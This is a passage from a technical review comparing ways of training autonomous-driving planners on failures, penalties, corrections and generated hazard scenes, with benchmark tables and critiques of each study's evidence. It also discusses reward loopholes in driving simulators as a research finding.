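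Using a scorer while driving may have a larger effect. DriveFuture, another planner in the comparison, scored 34.6 by itself, and its developers report 55.5 when a learned scorer helps choose its trajectory. The difference is about eight times NegWAM's total gain, though the two scores may come from different versions of the benchmark. Such a scorer also needs examples of bad trajectories, so negative examples may be more useful for choosing among plans than for training a planner that produces only one.

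### Results in another simulator

Zhang and colleagues also tested the planner, without further training, in HUGSIM, a closed-loop simulator that produces realistic camera images. The scores combine safety, comfort and the share of the route completed. UniAD is an older planner trained by imitation.

| HUGSIM scenes | Before further training | With NegWAM | UniAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 64.0 | 81.7 | 48.7 |
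| Medium | 16.1 | 15.8 | 29.5 |
| Hard | 16.1 | 14.2 | 27.3 |
| Extreme | 12.6 | 10.8 | 14.3 |
| Overall | 27.2 | 30.6 | 28.9 |

The overall gain comes entirely from the easy scenes. The score fell by about an eighth in the hard scenes, which Zhang and colleagues describe as nearly unchanged, and by a seventh in the extreme scenes. UniAD, which was trained without these trajectories marked as wrong, scored almost twice as high as NegWAM in the medium and hard scenes.

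This result is only weak evidence against the idea that negative examples prepare a planner for unusual situations, because the differences in the harder scenes are small and we don't know how much scores vary between runs. The comparison also omits the version with further ordinary training, so we can't tell how much of the large gain in easy scenes came from the negatives.

### When the same scorer labels and tests

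DriveDPO, NegWAM, and the scorer from Li and colleagues were all trained on labels from NAVSIM's scoring rules, and their main results are also NAVSIM scores. A planner can improve on such a test by learning to drive more safely or by learning details of the scoring program, such as where its maps put the edge of the road. The HUGSIM results matter because improvement in a different simulator is better evidence of safer driving.

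The negative examples can miss mistakes that the scorer's rules don't cover. DriveDPO's training never marks a plan as wrong just for running a red light, because PDMS ignores traffic lights. NegWAM uses EPDMS, so it can include such plans as negative examples. But if the annotations for a scene leave out a sofa in the road, a trajectory straight through it can get full marks in either system. Shang and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed formula can't capture every risk.

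NegWAM also gives all serious failures the same score of zero, whether a trajectory puts one wheel over the edge of the road or hits a pedestrian. Average distance is a crude measure of danger as well, because two cars can follow the same path a second apart and only one of them may meet a cyclist.

A small change in the scoring program can affect a planner's score more than negative examples do. *GuideFlow* (2025) reports an EPDMS of 43.0 on navhard for its planner, while Zhang and colleagues list the same planner at 27.1 under a corrected version of the scoring. The correction changes how the benchmark waives penalties for mistakes that the human driver also made. The two results may come from different variants of the planner, so the correction may not explain all of the 16-point difference, but negative examples raised NegWAM's score by only 2.2 points.

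### Manoeuvres and scenes that the negatives miss

NegWAM can learn only from failures that are on its list of trajectories and within a metre of the expert's path. Swerving into oncoming traffic to avoid a sofa would usually take the car several metres from that path, so NegWAM would have no negative example of the swerve, even if the training data contained the sofa. Widening the search would bring in such swerves, but also many trajectories that the planner would never choose, which seem to add little, judging by the results from DriveDPO and Li and colleagues.

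These experiments also don't compare negative examples with an equal number of extra safe ones. The preferred trajectory in a DriveDPO pair may be safer than what the human did, so part of the gain could come from having a better example to copy. Zhang and colleagues could test this by training the planner to accept, as alternatives, trajectories from the same list that score well and are as close to the expert's as the negatives are. If the score rose as much as it did with the negatives, the benefit would come from the scorer's extra information about each scene, and marking trajectories as wrong would not be essential.

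All of these methods add trajectories marked as wrong to scenes already in the recordings. A planner trained on a log without debris can learn from these trajectories how closely it may pass a parked van, but it still gets no examples of a sofa in the road.

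## Training on penalties and on the planner's own failures

DriveDPO and NegWAM learn from trajectories that a scoring program marked as wrong in recorded scenes. With reinforcement learning, a planner can instead learn from its own crashes in simulation.

### Imitation with penalties

Waymo tried this on a large scale with a planner called BC-SAC, which combines behaviour cloning with a standard reinforcement learning method, soft actor-critic. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, trained it on more than 100,000 miles of human driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. Its objective adds two parts:

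maximise over π:  E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ] + λ × E[ log π(a | s) ]

The first part comes from the planner's own driving in simulation. R is zero or negative, depending on how dangerous the car's position is at step t. The factor γ = 0.92 makes later penalties count for less, so a penalty ten steps away counts for 43% of its full value. The second part is ordinary behaviour cloning, which rewards the planner for giving a high probability to what the human did. The weight λ sets the balance between the two parts.

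A crash often results from a decision made a second or two earlier, so another network, the critic, learns to predict the total penalty that will follow each action. The planner then shifts towards actions with lower predicted penalties.

The penalties depend on two distances in metres. One is the distance d to the nearest vehicle, and the other is how far the car is beyond the edge of the road, e, which is negative while the car is still on it:

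collision term = min(d − 1, 0)

off-road term = −(1 + e), kept between −2 and 0

The planner gets a penalty of 0.6 at every step when it passes a parked van at 0.4 metres, 1 when it touches the van, and none when it stays more than a metre away. Unlike a plain imitation loss, these penalties apply only to errors in the dangerous direction, and they start before a failure, so the planner also learns from near misses. When Lu and colleagues replaced them with a flat penalty of 1 for each failure, the planner failed more often.

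### Hard scenes and small training sets

The team used Waymo's difficulty model to find the hardest segments, then trained each planner on all the data, the hardest 10% or the hardest 1%. A failure is any collision or departure from the road within the ten seconds. MGAIL, the closed-loop imitation method that Bronstein and colleagues used, has no penalty for collisions.

| Training data | Planner | Failures, hardest 1% of tests (%) | Failures, hardest 10% (%) | Failures, all tests (%) | Distance compared with the human (%) |
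|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Behaviour cloning | 9.74 | 6.72 | 4.35 | 99.0 |
| All | MGAIL | 7.28 | 4.22 | 2.48 | 99.6 |
| All | BC-SAC | 3.72 | 2.88 | 3.35 | 95.3 |
| Hardest 10% | Behaviour cloning | 5.79 | 3.45 | 3.64 | 98.1 |
| Hardest 10% | MGAIL | 4.21 | 2.57 | 2.45 | 96.6 |
| Hardest 10% | BC-SAC | 2.59 | 2.01 | 2.81 | 87.6 |
| Hardest 1% | Behaviour cloning | 7.66 | 7.84 | 6.85 | 94.1 |
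| Hardest 1% | MGAIL | 4.24 | 3.16 | 3.79 | 93.1 |
| Hardest 1% | BC-SAC | 3.61 | 2.96 | 3.38 | 75.0 |

The paper's headline result is that BC-SAC failed over 38% less often than MGAIL on the hardest scenes when both trained on the hardest 10% (failure rates of 2.59% and 4.21%). Compared with behaviour cloning, the reduction was 55%. BC-SAC's failure rate also varied less across difficulty levels, with a standard deviation of 0.37 percentage points, against 0.78 for MGAIL and 1.29 for behaviour cloning.

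BC-SAC's advantage disappears on the full test set, where MGAIL failed less often whether the two were trained on all the data or only the hardest 10%. BC-SAC also covered less ground, which isn't surprising because neither penalty encourages it to move. In a smaller experiment, adding a small reward for progress made the car go considerably further without a large rise in failures.

Training with rewards alone worked less well. A planner trained on the hardest 10% with the same penalties but no imitation failed in 4.33% of the hardest tests and 5.60% of all tests. It covered only 71% of the human's distance, with more swerving and abrupt acceleration.

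The hardest 1% contains only 40,000 segments, or about 110 hours. When behaviour cloning trained on this set instead of the hardest 10%, its failure rate on the hardest 10% of tests more than doubled. BC-SAC also got worse, but it still did about as well as when it trained on everything. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that penalties can make up for scarce demonstrations.

MGAIL complicates that explanation. It has no collision penalty, yet its failure rate on the hardest 1% of tests was almost the same with either of the smaller training sets (4.21% and 4.24%). Practice in closed loop may therefore account for much of the resilience. When the planners were trained on the hardest 10% of the data, MGAIL's failure rate on the hardest tests was 1.6 percentage points lower than behaviour cloning's, and BC-SAC's was another 1.6 points lower. These gaps only roughly separate the effect of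 closed-loop practice from that of the penalty, since the planners also differ in other ways.

### How CaRL practised

CaRL held up best in the tests with new cities and disturbed control, and it learned without copying any human driving. It receives a top-down picture of the scene from the simulator and chooses an acceleration and a steering command. Jaeger and colleagues trained it with proximal policy optimisation, which tries slightly random actions and makes those that turn out better than expected more likely. The reward at each step is

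reward = (percentage of the route covered in this step) × (soft penalty factors) − T

A soft penalty factor is 1 while the car obeys a rule and lower while the car breaks it. If the factor for speeding were 0.5, covering 0.2% of the route while speeding would earn 0.1 points instead of 0.2. A collision ends the drive and subtracts one point (T = 1). A car that crashes 40% of the way along the route also loses the 60 points it could still have earned, so nearly all of what it loses is from the unfinished route.

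Such a simple reward gives the planner little guidance, and the planner needed a lot of training before it worked. When each update used 256 simulated steps, planners in the CARLA simulator scored 34 points with an older, more detailed reward and 21 with the simple one. With 1,024 steps per update, the score fell to 2 with the detailed reward and rose to 38 with the simple one. The final CARLA version trained on 300 million steps and scored 64, and the nuPlan version trained on 500 million.

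Canevaro and colleagues suggest that exploration, along with the reward and practice in closed loop, made CaRL robust, because its random actions took it to bad positions from which it had to recover. Exploration is the more natural explanation for CaRL's results in the noise tests, and the reward is the more natural explanation for its progress in the new cities. One could test this by training an imitation planner in closed loop with similar random disturbances and no penalty for crashing. If it coped with the noise as well as CaRL does, penalties for crashing would not be needed to explain CaRL's robustness to noise.

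CaRL's CARLA results also suggest that learning from crashes doesn't account for all of its performance. PlanT, an imitation planner, scored only two points lower after learning to copy a rule-based expert's safe driving in the same types of dangerous scene, though it had somewhat more collisions. The expert had advance information from the simulator about which scenario was coming.

### Correcting the planner's own mistakes

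*RefineDrive* (Sun, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows its planner what it should have done, which a penalty does not. The planner is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a language model that can read images and has been adapted to output a trajectory.

The method first runs the trained planner on its own training scenes and collects the plans that cause a collision or leave the road. NAVSIM's simulator diagnoses each failure by recording when it happens. For a collision, it also records the type of object and its position in the camera image, and for a road departure, the side on which the car leaves the road. To find a correction, a program searches a bank of human trajectories for ones close to the failed plan and checks them in the current scene until one passes the tests for collisions, road edges and time to collision. If the failed plan stopped one metre into the car ahead, the correction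 might be a similar stop that begins slightly earlier.

The planner next trains to produce the diagnosis and the correction when given the scene and its own failed plan. It does this only in training, and on the road it plans directly, without revising its plan.

In the last stage, the planner proposes several trajectories for each scene, and training favours those with above-average rewards:

reward = 2F + (1 − F/2) × S + F × P/4

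F is 1 if the trajectory passes all three safety tests and 0 otherwise. S ranges from 0 to 1 and is higher when safety margins are wider and violations happen later. P measures progress. An unsafe plan scores at most 1 and a safe plan at least 2, so no amount of progress can make up for a crash. A plan that crashes after three seconds scores higher than an otherwise similar one that crashes after one second.

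| Training | No at-fault collision | Stayed on the road | Progress | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 98.6 | 95.8 | 81.1 | 87.7 |
| Then corrections taken from the human's own trajectory | 98.6 | 96.1 | 81.6 | 88.2 |
| Then nearby safe corrections, without a diagnosis | 98.5 | 96.2 | 81.7 | 88.3 |
| Then nearby safe corrections, with a diagnosis | 98.7 | 96.4 | 82.0 | 88.6 |
| The same, then PDMS as the reward | 98.2 | 97.8 | 87.2 | 91.1 |
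| The same, then the layered reward | 98.7 | 98.2 | 87.2 | 91.7 |
| Layered reward with no correction stage | 97.8 | 97.7 | 88.8 | 91.2 |

Reinforcement learning produced most of the improvement, raising the PDMS by 3.5 points without any corrections, compared with 4.0 for the full method. The PDMS understates how much the corrections improve safety, because leaving them out lowered the collision score from 98.7 to 97.8 but also raised progress, which largely offset the drop.

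Training on corrections close to the failed plan worked slightly better than training on the human's own trajectory, even though the corrections scored slightly lower on average as driving (95.4 against 95.8). As with negative examples, corrections seem most useful when they differ only slightly from what the planner already does. But the gaps are only a few tenths of a point, and the paper doesn't report how much results vary between training runs.

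The full method barely changed the collision score, which rose from 98.6 to 98.7. The gains were in staying on the road and making progress. NegWAM's negatives also improved road-keeping but did not reduce collisions. RefineDrive did cover more ground with the same number of collisions, which is a modest safety gain. Sun, Luo and colleagues did not compare the correction stage with an equal amount of extra imitation training, so we can't tell how much of its 0.9-point gain came from training on the failures.

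### Scenes where every attempt fails

Learning from trial and error needs some trials to go better than others. Many recent planners compare each attempt with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If eight attempts at a difficult left turn all score zero, none is better than average and the planner learns nothing from them. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Unleashing VLA Potentials in Autonomous Driving via Explicit Learning from Failures* that this happens persistently in rare, dangerous scenes, because the planner's earlier imitation training limits what it tries.

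ELF-VLA uses a larger model to explain what went wrong, and the planner tries again with that explanation. If the new attempt scores higher than the original eight, it joins the group. With a score of 0.9, for example, its advantage would be 2.8 and that of each failed attempt −0.35, so the group again provides a training signal. The real reward has other terms, but the principle is the same. ELF-VLA scores 91.0 on the ordinary NAVSIM test, slightly below RefineDrive.

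The larger model has the human's trajectory as input when it writes its explanation. The planner may therefore improve because the explanation contains hints about that trajectory, and the analysis of the failure may add little.

Sun, Luo and colleagues mention two related methods. SafeAlign-VLA pairs descriptions of failures with safe alternatives. In FIRE-VLA, when the planner fails, a version of it that has information about what happens next teaches it. All these methods give the planner something to copy as well as something to avoid, so their results can't show the effect of training on failures alone.

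### What a world model learns from bad driving

A world model is a network that predicts what will happen if the car takes a given series of actions. A planner can use it to compare many actions before choosing one. In SAFER, Qu and colleagues trained such a model on about 610 hours of simulated driving that included more than 30,000 collisions.

Most of the collisions came from 13 half-trained planners. The team also made a competent planner make deliberate mistakes, such as keeping the accelerator pressed when it should have braked. The program allowed these mistakes only while there was still time to stop. The team recorded what the competent planner would have done in every situation.

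A cloned policy, which maps each situation straight to an action, can use only those recorded answers. It learns to brake when the car approaches a queue too fast, but it learns nothing from the crash that followed in the recording. The world model also learns from the crash. One part of it estimates the chance that a series of actions will end in a collision within 1.6 seconds.

The collision predictor could wrongly learn that braking causes crashes, because hard braking and danger occur together in recordings. Qu and colleagues therefore penalised it whenever its risk estimate rose after they added more braking to the same actions.

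They then compared different ways of using the same trained model to drive 76 CARLA routes. The driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for collisions and traffic violations.

| Way of driving | Driving score | Pedestrians hit per 100 km | Vehicles hit per 100 km | Routes finished without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy | 0.65 | 19.5 | 27.9 | 38.6% |
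| Planning by predicted reward | 0.62 | 20.6 | 31.7 | 38.2% |
| With the collision predictor | 0.70 | 12.7 | 28.3 | 50.4% |
| After more practice on its own driving | 0.77 | 8.8 | 20.6 | 57.5% |

Planning with the world model was no better than the cloned policy until the planner also used the predicted collision risk. Using it raised the driving score by 0.08 (95% interval 0.03 to 0.13) and mostly prevented collisions with pedestrians. The cloned policy had already learned from the correct actions in the same bad situations, so this is some of the better evidence that the outcomes of failures carry information beyond those actions. The evidence would be stronger with a comparison version trained without the collisions.

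A method with a world model doesn't necessarily use that information well. Qu and colleagues trained four other learning methods on an enlarged set of recordings, without the competent planner's answers. DreamerV3, which also learns a world model, scored 0.82, while SAFER scored 0.80 after retraining on the enlarged set. TD-MPC2, another method with a world model, scored 0.43. DreamerV3 hit 1.1 pedestrians per 100 km and SAFER hit 5.5, so the competent planner's answers were evidently not essential to learning from these crashes.

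The collision predictor was also much better at anticipating other drivers' crashes than SAFER's own. One second before impact, it gave at least 95% of the recorded collisions a probability above one half. In the last 1.6 seconds before impact, it flagged only 4–5% of the collisions that the final system caused. Selection explains part of this gap, because the planner avoids the crashes that are predicted, leaving those that are not. A low predicted risk is therefore weak evidence that the chosen plan is safe.

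### Traffic that does not react

BC-SAC was trained among vehicles that repeated their recorded movements. If it slowed down more than the human driver had, the car behind could run into it. Lu and colleagues examined 40 failures of each planner, and 15 of BC-SAC's were such collisions, compared with 6 of MGAIL's. BC-SAC's advantage may therefore be larger than the failure rates indicate.

A planner can also learn the wrong lesson from unrealistic traffic. If other vehicles hit it whenever it slows down, it may learn that caution is dangerous. Qu and colleagues met this problem in MetaDrive, a second simulator with replayed traffic. They switched off their rule about braking while SAFER trained there, because braking could cause a collision.

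The same flaw may have helped BC-SAC learn to drive. Jaeger and colleagues point out that a car could avoid all of BC-SAC's penalties by never moving if other vehicles braked for it. BC-SAC moves because it also imitates humans, and because replayed vehicles run into a stationary car. CaRL trains with both replayed vehicles and vehicles that follow simple rules, which is a sensible precaution, although the rule-following vehicles are not very realistic either.

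### Odd ways to earn a reward

Under the older CARLA reward, which came from a planner called Roach, a car scored points for matching a desired speed, including zero at a red light. Jaeger and colleagues found that some planners trained with this reward learned to wait at green lights. Lights in CARLA are red for much longer than they are green, so a car that stayed put could soon score more points for standing still. Most of these planners eventually stopped doing this, but they still slowed down when approaching a green light, apparently because that made them more likely to reach it when it was red.

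CaRL's reward closes this loophole because a route has only 100 points and a stationary car earns none of them. The nuPlan version makes an exception by adding a small bonus for every moment without a serious violation, because its simulations last 15 seconds even if the car finishes early.

Gaps in the penalties have a similar effect. BC-SAC's reward has no term for lanes, and 7 of its 40 examined failures were collisions after it had strayed into another lane or merged badly. MGAIL had no collisions of this kind. When RefineDrive's developers used PDMS as the reward, progress rose by five points but the collision score fell from 98.7 to 98.2. Their layered reward prevented progress from rising while the collision score fell. But developers have to notice each problem before they can write a rule against it.

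### Failures that the simulator leaves out

During training, a planner can crash only into things that its simulator contains. CaRL's CARLA version was trained and tested on the same seven types of dangerous scenario. RefineDrive looks for failures in NAVSIM's recorded scenes, using NAVSIM's rules and a four-second window, so like NegWAM it does not train on hazards missing from the recordings.

The benefits of practice can be limited to the places where a planner practised. In SAFER, a million further steps of the planner's own driving raised its score by 0.07 on routes in the four towns where it practised, but did not improve its score in two towns that had supplied no training data.

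The mix of failures also matters. Qu and colleagues analysed about 21,000 recorded collisions. Fewer than 2,900 involved pedestrians, and the predictor predicted the timing of those less accurately than that of collisions with vehicles. The team then retrained the system with more driving, including some in which pedestrians stepped into the car's path. The retrained system hit 5.5 pedestrians per 100 km, down from 8.8, but got stuck on 11.0% of routes, up from 6.6%.

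None of these planners has been shown to transfer what it learned to a real car. CaRL and SAFER both rely on a perfect top-down view that no real car has. Qu and colleagues suggest staging recoverable mistakes on a proving ground with a safety driver, which would at least make it possible to use real obstacles, such as a sofa.

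## Training on generated dangerous scenes

NegWAM and RefineDrive train on new trajectories for the car, but the other road users in their scenes still do what they did in the recording. In another remedy, researchers change a recorded scene by moving another road user into the car's way, then work out how the car could stay safe and train the planner to copy that response. Researchers often use a planner's crashes to choose the scenes, but the planner doesn't have to train on a crash.

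### Building a cut-in

Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, describe a hazard in a formal language for conditions with times attached. A program then makes small changes to a five-second scene until it meets the conditions. In a cut-in, another vehicle must move into the car's lane and end up dangerously close in front if the car doesn't react. The program judges the gap against a safe minimum in metres:

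safe gap = max( 2, 0.8v + v²/(2a) − u²/9 )

Here v is the car's speed and u is the other vehicle's, both in metres per second, and a is the car's maximum deceleration. The 0.8 is a reaction time in seconds, and the last term is the distance the other vehicle needs to stop at 4.5 m/s².

Suppose the car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h), and another vehicle enters its lane 17 metres ahead at 14 m/s. If the car can brake at 4.5 m/s², the safe gap is 12 + 25 − 21.8 = 15.2 metres. The actual gap is larger, so the scene passes the program's check that the car can avoid the danger. Over the next two seconds, the other vehicle slows to 10 m/s. If the car keeps its speed, the gap shrinks to 11 metres. Even with emergency braking at 8 m/s², the car would need a gap of 12 + 14.1 − 11.1 = 15 metres, so a car that ignores the cut-in is in danger.

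The program then holds the other vehicle's path fixed and works out a safe response for the car. The car keeps to its original path until 0.6 seconds after the other vehicle's sideways movement becomes noticeable. From then on, the program looks for a small change that restores a safe gap without the car leaving its lane or hitting anyone. In one of the paper's examples, the car brakes at 2.8 m/s².

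This answer relies on the other vehicle's future path, which a planner on the road would not have. Zeng and colleagues therefore also tested a car that simply brakes in its lane after the same delay. It avoided a collision in all 284 cut-in and sudden-braking scenes that had passed their independent checks, without needing to brake harder than 2 m/s².

Planning the two vehicles in this order keeps the hazard realistic. When the program planned both at once, the other vehicle followed the car's evasive manoeuvre, and in 41% of cut-ins it would have hit a car that didn't react. When the car's safety conditions could also move the other vehicle, the program mostly pushed that vehicle back out of the way, and the share of usable scenes fell from 71% to 1%.

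### Early results

An early version of this remedy, STRIVE, appeared in 2021 in *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* by Rempe, Philion and colleagues. It used a learned model of how vehicles move to change the surrounding traffic until a rule-based planner crashed, then searched for a way to avoid the crash. Tuning the planner on these collisions and ordinary scenes together made its ordinary driving worse. Adding a separate mode for dangerous situations avoided this problem, but the mode helps only if the car recognises the danger in time to switch.

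A neural network has far more adjustable parameters than a rule-based planner, so it may be able to learn both kinds of driving at once. Wang, Lan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety with Collision Scenario Integration*, using scenes in which another vehicle hits the car. They generated 53,510 scenes from text descriptions and kept 1,902, which they call Collision2k. In each of these, at least one trajectory from a fixed list would have avoided the collision.

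The planner built by Wang, Lan and colleagues has no safe demonstration to copy. It learns to predict how a simulator would score every trajectory on a list, including those marked as wrong. On 200 test scenes from Collision2k, its overall score rose from 26.6 to 41.5 out of 100, which they report as a 56% improvement. However, the planner that scored 26.6 had also trained by imitation. The same design scored 33.6 without imitation or collision scenes, so the collision scenes account for at most about half of the gain, and some of that half may come from longer training.

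The planner's score on ordinary driving stayed almost the same, at 83.2 compared with 83.3 for the version without imitation or collision scenes. It kept this score with about one batch of collision scenes for every ten ordinary batches. With one for every five, the score fell to 80.2, and the planner did no better on the collision scenes.

In *Controllable Collision Scenario Generation via Collision Pattern Prediction*, Chen, Kung and colleagues (2025) built a larger collection, COLLIDE, with 8,586 collisions of five types, such as rear-end crashes and left turns across oncoming traffic. They made these by changing another vehicle's path in nuScenes recordings so that it would meet the car at a chosen place and time. They then trained a generator on COLLIDE to produce new scenes, and report that updating planners with these scenes reduced collisions. But the planners they tested follow rules,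 so the result is little evidence of how the training would affect networks that learn from recordings.

### Fifty scenes aimed at one planner

In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) generated scenes to target the weaknesses of two camera-based planners, SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive. They first checked why the planners crashed on NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop benchmark with realistic images. Each planner had detected the other vehicle in about 96% of its collisions, so the researchers retrained only the planning part.

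Producing the camera images for one scene takes about 1.4 hours on a graphics processor, and finding a good attack takes dozens of attempts. The researchers therefore attacked a stand-in, which combines a copy of the planner's planning part with a small network that supplies exact positions instead of images. They searched for varied kinds of attack by moving another vehicle towards wherever the stand-in planned to go.

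For each attack, another program searched for the escape that kept the car farthest from the attacker. It rejected the scene if no escape kept at least four metres clear after a one-second delay, which ruled out 15% of attacks. The team rendered 50 scenes for each planner and mixed them with ordinary recordings. The rendered scenes made up about 14% of the training examples. Before this training, SparseDrive hit the attacker in 32 of its 50 scenes and DiffusionDrive in 26, so the real planners already avoided a collision in many of the scenes.

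The table shows collision rates on NeuroNCAP, averaged over three training runs. Every retrained version had 50 new scenes of the kind shown.

| Scenes added to training | SparseDrive (%) | DiffusionDrive (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 28.0 | 37.5 |
| Recoveries from a disturbed position | 23.8 | 34.7 |
| Scripted stationary and oncoming vehicles | 17.9 | 34.3 |
| Near misses, with the recorded path as the answer | 19.1 | 38.8 |
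| Attacks made for SparseDrive | 12.2 | 30.8 |
| Attacks made for DiffusionDrive | 15.7 | 19.2 |

Each planner improved most when it trained on scenes generated to attack it. SparseDrive gained 15.8 points from its own scenes and 12.3 from DiffusionDrive's. DiffusionDrive gained 18.3 points from its own scenes but only 6.7 from SparseDrive's. These results suggest that the planners share some weaknesses but not others. With only two planners, we can't tell which result is more typical.

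The advantage of targeted scenes is slightly smaller than it looks in the table, because the scripted scenes also had poorer safe answers. When Seyam and colleagues trained DiffusionDrive on the same scripted scenes with safe answers from their own escape program, its collision rate was 30.8%. That is the fair comparison with the 19.2% for targeted scenes, and the difference is still large. Training on the attacks made for SparseDrive also gave 30.8%, so for DiffusionDrive they were no better than scripted scenes with good answers.

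The training seems to make routine driving only slightly worse. On ordinary nuScenes recordings, collision rates hardly changed, and the average distance from the human's path rose from 0.61 to 0.67 metres for SparseDrive and from 0.57 to 0.58 for DiffusionDrive. But these are open-loop tests, and the paper includes no closed-loop measure of progress, so the planners may have become slower or more hesitant in ways these figures don't capture.

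### How much depends on the safe answer

Zeng and colleagues obtained a much smaller gain from the scenes they generated with formal conditions. They continued training Diffusion Planner on its original nuPlan data plus generated scenes of cut-ins and sudden braking on motorways, which made up a ninth of the examples. They tested it on 616 dangerous scenes from their own generator and 640 from a version of a competing generator, which balances hand-set weights instead of meeting fixed conditions. They counted an at-fault collision or a departure from the road as a failure.

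They also tested it on the 559 original scenes, before the program added a hazard to each. The last column gives the change in distance covered in these calm scenes, as a percentage of the recorded driver's distance.

| Scenes added to training | Failures, own generator (%) | Failures, competing generator (%) | Change in distance (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8 | 55.3 | – |
| The original scenes, without hazards | 40.5 | 57.7 | +1.3 |
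| 101 scenes from a simpler generator | 45.0 | 61.6 | +2.4 |
| Their generated scenes | 34.0 | 53.4 | −1.1 |
| The same, with a 1.5-second gap in the answer | 26.7 | 46.5 | −3.7 |
| The same, with harder braking by the vehicle ahead | 24.2 | 43.1 | −4.2 |
| Scenes from the competing generator | 28.2 | 47.4 | −2.6 |
| The same, with a 1.5-second gap in the answer | 21.7 | 42.5 | −4.5 |

With the default answers, failures fell only from 36.8% to 34.0%. Even that may overstate the gain, because the researchers chose the test scenes partly based on whether the planner without added scenes failed or nearly failed in them. But adding the original scenes without hazards made the planner worse, and the hazards and their answers reduced failures by 6.5 points compared with that version.

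Training on the 101 scenes from the simpler generator raised the failure rate to 45.0%. These scenes made up the same share of training as the 1,121 scenes in the main set, so the planner saw each one about eleven times as often. Too much repetition may have caused the increase, but the experiment doesn't separate its effect from that of scene quality.

Changing the safe answer reduced failures more than adding the default scenes had. In the default answers, the car typically came within 0.84 seconds of the vehicle ahead, or about 13 metres at 15 m/s. When the researchers required a gap of 1.5 seconds (22.5 metres) soon after the attack began, failures fell by another 7.3 points with the same attacks. A longer gap in the competing generator's answers had a similar effect.

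The planner had learned to drive more cautiously, and it covered less distance in the calm scenes. Its failure rate in those scenes also fell, from 5.4% to 1.8%, which may make up for the lost distance. On 60 ordinary nuPlan recordings, its failure rate did not change and its progress changed by at most one point.

### Hidden road users

Ma, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OnCue*, generated hazards that start out of sight, such as a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van. They add a pedestrian, cyclist or vehicle to a recorded Waymo scene and set when it comes into view and when it would meet a car that doesn't react to it. The time between these two moments is the time available to respond.

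More time doesn't help every planner. As the time available rose from one second to three, PDM-Closed's collision rate with cyclists fell from 59.1% to 5.5%, but the rate for LatentDriver, a learned planner, rose from 66% to 82%. LatentDriver often failed to brake, and in some of the short-notice scenes it seems to have avoided the cyclist only by passing first.

A program looks for a safe response by trying up to 1,316 combinations of braking, steering and speed changes. Ma and colleagues trained LatentDriver on an equal mix of these responses and ordinary recordings. For comparison, they trained another copy for just as long on the recordings alone. The first three results below come from the 484 tests in which the program had found a safe response after the hazard came into view. The last two come from all 644 tests.

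| Result | Recordings only | With OnCue scenes | With OnCue scenes, hidden views only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit the hidden road user | 78.4% | 23.7% | 26.9% |
| Responded safely | 6.5% | 37.8% | 41.9% |
| Never set off the hazard, or arrived late | 11.1% | 28.6% | 22.1% |
| Hit another road user | 0.4% | 4.6% | 2.4% |
| Distance in 8 seconds with the hazard removed | 71.1 m | 58.4 m | 65.1 m |

Collisions with the hidden road user fell by 54.8 points, but safe responses rose by only 31.3 points. Some hazards start moving only when the car gets close enough, so a slow car may never trigger them. Others move on a fixed schedule, and a slow car may reach them after the danger has passed. Such runs can end without a collision, but they don't count as safe responses.

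In ordinary scenes with no hazard, the training also made the car cover 18% less distance and hit other road users more often. Part of the hesitation came from training examples in which the planner could see through the van and react early. When the researchers trained it only on examples with a realistic, blocked view, the planner drove further and responded safely more often, but it collided slightly more often with the hidden road user.

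### Checking whether the planner just became slower

Ma and colleagues used a slowed-driving control to see how much of the improvement came from lower speed. They reduced each movement chosen by the planner trained on recordings alone to 90%, 80%, 70% or 60% of its original size, which slowed the car without teaching the planner anything about hazards. They then estimated how often this slowed planner would collide if it covered the same average distance as the planner trained with OnCue.

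The slowed planner would hit the hidden road user in about 47% of tests. Slowing down therefore reproduces about 31 points of the 54.8-point improvement, or 57%. The other 23.5 points are better evidence that the planner trained with OnCue learned when to respond. The slowed planner arrived late or failed to set off the hazard about as often as that planner, but rarely responded safely.

In another check, the researchers looked only at the roughly 115 tests where, with the hazard removed, the planner trained with OnCue drove at least as far as the one trained on recordings alone. In these tests, the collision rate was 42.0% for the planner trained with OnCue and 77.1% for the other. The tests aren't a random sample, but they also suggest that lower speed doesn't fully explain the drop in collisions.

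The planner did no better in 148 encounters that occurred naturally in the recordings. It made contact with the other road user in 23.4% of them, compared with 3.4% for the planner trained on recordings alone. In most of these cases, a replayed vehicle ran into it from behind, as also happened to BC-SAC. When Ma and colleagues let the following vehicles brake almost immediately, the rate fell to 4.1%, which removes most of the apparent harm but still shows no benefit. The planner also stopped in about 29 of the encounters, up from four.

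### Why the gains differ so much

The choice of test scenes explains some of the difference between these trials. The OnCue test scenes come from the same generator as the training scenes, and LatentDriver started out failing most of them, so it had a lot of room to improve. Wang, Lan and colleagues also tested on scenes from their own generator. On recorded scenes that their starting planner had failed, the score rose from 26.4 to 40.0, but almost any different planner would score higher on scenes chosen that way. NeuroNCAP is a more independent test, because other researchers designed it and it produces images by a different method from the one used for the training scenes.

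Even so, a planner can improve on one kind of generated danger without improving on another. The near misses in the trial by Seyam and colleagues imitate Challenger, Xu, Li and colleagues' collection of hostile traffic. Training on them cut DiffusionDrive's collision rate on Challenger from 1.67% to 0.63%, the best result of any version, but the planner crashed slightly more often on NeuroNCAP after this training. Challenger tests plans open-loop and compares them with a recorded driver who doesn't react to the hazard, so a planner scores well by doing what it learned from these training scenes.

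The quality of the safe answer matters too, as the longer following gap shows, but a crude answer can do almost as well in a simple test. DiffusionDrive's collision rate on the scripted scenes was 33.1% when the safe answer was always to brake as hard as possible, and 30.8% when it was a carefully planned escape. NeuroNCAP's scenes have a single hostile vehicle and no cross traffic, so stopping usually avoids the collision, but braking that hard on a busy motorway could cause one.

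### Hazards missing from the training scenes

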